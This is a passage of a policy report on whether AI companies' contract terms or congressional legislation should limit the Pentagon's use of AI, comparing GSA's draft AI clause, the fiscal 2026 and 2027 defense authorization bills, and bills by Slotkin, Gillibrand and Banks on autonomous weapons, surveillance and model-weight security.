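Other critics worry about the power that contracts give companies. An article in Tech Policy Press describes "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use an important technology. According to the article, such restrictions are legal and common, but firms should not use their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security. People who support Anthropic's limits may also dislike those set by another company. An article in Lawfare gives the hypothetical example of xAI refusing to let a future president use its models for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

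### The case for letting companies set limits

Legislation is slow, and AI companies release new models several times a year. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By contrast, OpenAI got two more sentences on surveillance added to its contract over a weekend. A contract can therefore set a limit while Congress is still working on one. This is a good argument for using contracts as a stopgap, but it does not show that they should be the permanent source of the rules.

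Suppliers also learn from training and testing where their models are unreliable, and a law that listed those faults would soon be out of date. This argument supports Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the company based on the unreliability of current models. It gives much less support to the ban on mass surveillance, where the danger is that the model works well. Suppliers' knowledge is also a reason to require them to share it. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can get enough data about proprietary systems to check them properly.

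Tillipman concedes that a supplier's technical controls may be the most meaningful protection available. A filter can stop a forbidden search as it happens, which neither a contract nor a statute can do by itself.

The third reply is that private firms may decline work. After Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon kept hiring it for other jobs. Trope's examples include detecting corrosion on Navy ships and supporting aircraft maintenance. Google did not regulate anyone by turning down a project, since the Pentagon could find another supplier. The government should have the same freedom to drop a company whose conditions it dislikes.

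That reply assumes that a company that refuses the government's terms loses only the contract. Anthropic lost much more, because the government also excluded it under the supply-chain law. CCIA, the technology trade association, argues that the appeals court's decision upholding the exclusion undermines companies' freedom to set commercial terms and could let the government use that law to coerce them.

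All three replies are better defenses of contracts that add to the law than of contracts that replace it. Contracts and law can also reinforce each other. Several of the Pentagon's suppliers have accepted "all lawful uses", so if Congress prohibited a use, those agreements would no longer allow it, and nobody would have to renegotiate them. The prohibition would also cover open models, whose developers may have no say in how the military uses them.

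Laws have enforcement problems too, because the government interprets them first. But inspectors general, courts and congressional committees can look into a breach of the law without waiting for a supplier to complain.

### Attempts at a general rule

The table compares the main attempts using the seven questions from the hypothetical Air Force repair depot. Where Congress would restrict a use directly, both the agency and the company would lose the power to decide whether to allow it.

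| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would settle | In whose favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause (June draft) | Proposal; comments closed August 3 | Rights in custom work; use of government data; part of the dispute process | Government on data and custom work; suppliers on disputes |
| Defense authorization act, fiscal 2026 | Law; main AI deadlines in 2027 and 2028 | None of the seven fully; requires tests and reports | Government, which gets its own evidence about models |
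| House defense bill, fiscal 2027 | Passed the House in July | Rights in delivered technical data | Government |
| Senate defense bill, fiscal 2027 | Committee approval only, at last report | Some permitted uses in weapons; data rights; ease of changing suppliers | Congress on weapons; government on the rest |
| Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills on military use | Introduced | Permitted uses | Congress |
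| Banks and Gillibrand's reporting bill | Introduced | What the Pentagon can see of a supplier's security and its models' failures | Government |

#### GSA's contract clause

GSA came closest to writing one set of terms for every supplier. At least on paper, its March draft would have settled permitted uses in the government's favor by granting a broad license, and refusals by banning them. The clause would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

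Many of the companies bound by the clause could not have complied with it. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model met the clause's terms, although its only agreement with that developer is a standard online form it cannot negotiate.

A uniform clause addresses Tillipman's complaint that each contract binds only its own parties, but not her complaint about democratic accountability, because a purchasing agency would have written the rule. GSA first sought comments on the draft through the process for a routine catalog update, with little time to respond, rather than through ordinary rulemaking, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains. GSA postponed the clause after industry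 asked for more time, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

The June version is mostly about data. PubKGroup, a publisher of procurement news, reports that the government would own its data and any custom developments, and that suppliers could not train models on government data and would have 72 hours to report an incident. If "custom developments" includes fine-tuned models, an agency could own the version it paid to adapt, though not the underlying model. Suppliers gained some protection in disputes. Crowell & Moring notes that the government would have to give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

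The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but called the obligations on developers of open models unworkable. The clause requires contractors to pass its terms down to the companies behind the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the firm using them, and so no reason to accept those terms.

GSA said in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that it wanted comments before deciding whether to proceed by formal rulemaking or by a "deviation", an exception to its existing rules. It does not appear to have issued a final clause since. Even a final clause would cover only GSA's own contracts, not the Pentagon's prototype agreements.

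#### The 2026 defense act

Congress passes a defense authorization act nearly every year, so the act is one of the few reliable ways to legislate on AI. The fiscal year 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), but the main ones leave the Pentagon and its suppliers to decide which uses are permitted.

The act instead requires the Pentagon to check the AI it buys. A team led by its chief digital and AI officer must set performance standards and testing procedures, and the Pentagon must develop security requirements for AI contractors. These duties could reduce its reliance on suppliers' claims about their own models. But Congress did not set a minimum score, and assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool used by 200 analysts could therefore go unassessed, even if its mistakes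 could do serious damage.

Another provision requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and to explain the waiver. The Pentagon can still rewrite the directive.

The act also does little about systems that the military rents. A separate Tech Policy Press article criticizes Congress for ignoring subscription products such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the company owns and licenses to the Army. For these products, the contract still determines who holds the system and who can withdraw it.

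#### The 2027 defense bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further on June 10, when it approved its bill for fiscal year 2027. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes it, the bill would:

- require that human operators can supervise an autonomous weapon and intervene or shut it down;
- require records of how the system selected its targets;
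- write the Pentagon's existing review process for such weapons into law;
- forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The Senate bill keeps the Pentagon's flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it would not clearly forbid the earlier hypothetical strike in which an officer approved only an area of desert and a type of target. But it would require that someone be able to watch the system and stop it, and it would let investigators later find out why the system chose a particular truck, neither of which OpenAI's published clauses guarantee.

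The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely accepted lethal autonomous weapons. It assigned the testing of these weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. Liang found the bill less specific than rival Democratic proposals on domestic surveillance, the subject on which the talks with Anthropic finally failed.

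The House bill defers more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible for each use of force. The advocacy group ARI criticized the House draft for not strengthening human control.

Both chambers would shift power from suppliers to the government in other ways. The Senate bill would require competition for AI models and protection against dependence on one vendor, according to War on the Rocks. Both bills would also presume that the government gets broad rights in the technical data a contractor delivers, unless the contractor proves otherwise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposes the presumption, arguing that the Pentagon can already negotiate and pay for the rights it needs. The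 presumption may do little to give the government model weights, because a company that sells only access to its model does not deliver them.

The bills ran into trouble for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's bill the week before the House vote. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with one that only a Senate committee had passed. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

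#### Bills prompted by the dispute

Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator and former Pentagon official, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, less than three weeks after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorization, to spy on Americans or to launch nuclear weapons, according to Senator Slotkin's office (2026). The first two bans closely resemble Anthropic's, but they would apply to every supplier.

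Slotkin's reasoning differs from Anthropic's. In a one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), her office argued that some military decisions must stay with humans regardless of how well AI could make them, a reason for a ban that would still hold when the models improved.

Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democratic senator, proposed less absolute limits in June. Her bill would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve high-consequence uses, such as lethal targeting and domestic surveillance, and to notify Congress. It would prohibit most fully autonomous weapons but allow semiautonomous missile defense, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Allowing such defenses would address the Pentagon's argument about incoming missiles better than a flat ban would.

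The effect of the surveillance bans would depend heavily on their definitions. A statute that left "surveillance" undefined would have the same gap that Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, saw in OpenAI's contract. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, argue that agencies should need a warrant for much of the data they buy about Americans. Such a law would restrict the purchases whether or not an agency used AI.

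Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the Senate committee to include her bill in its text, but the committee mostly used a later bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, along with large parts of one by Mark Kelly, another Democratic senator. The committee's Republican majority still accepted the Democrats' language.

Support for keeping humans in charge extends beyond the bills' sponsors. Vice President JD Vance urged Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said troops must be "very careful" with AI. NOTUS does not report that either man endorsed a bill. Hegseth has publicly argued against "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", an objection that applies more to suppliers' limits than to limits set by Congress.

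In October Gillibrand joined Jim Banks, a Republican, on a bill that would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, report the theft of weights within 72 hours, and report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of judging them material. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, writes that the bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The four prototype agreements of 2025 would qualify if that threshold refers to their ceilings, but not if it refers to the money known to be obligated.

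Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
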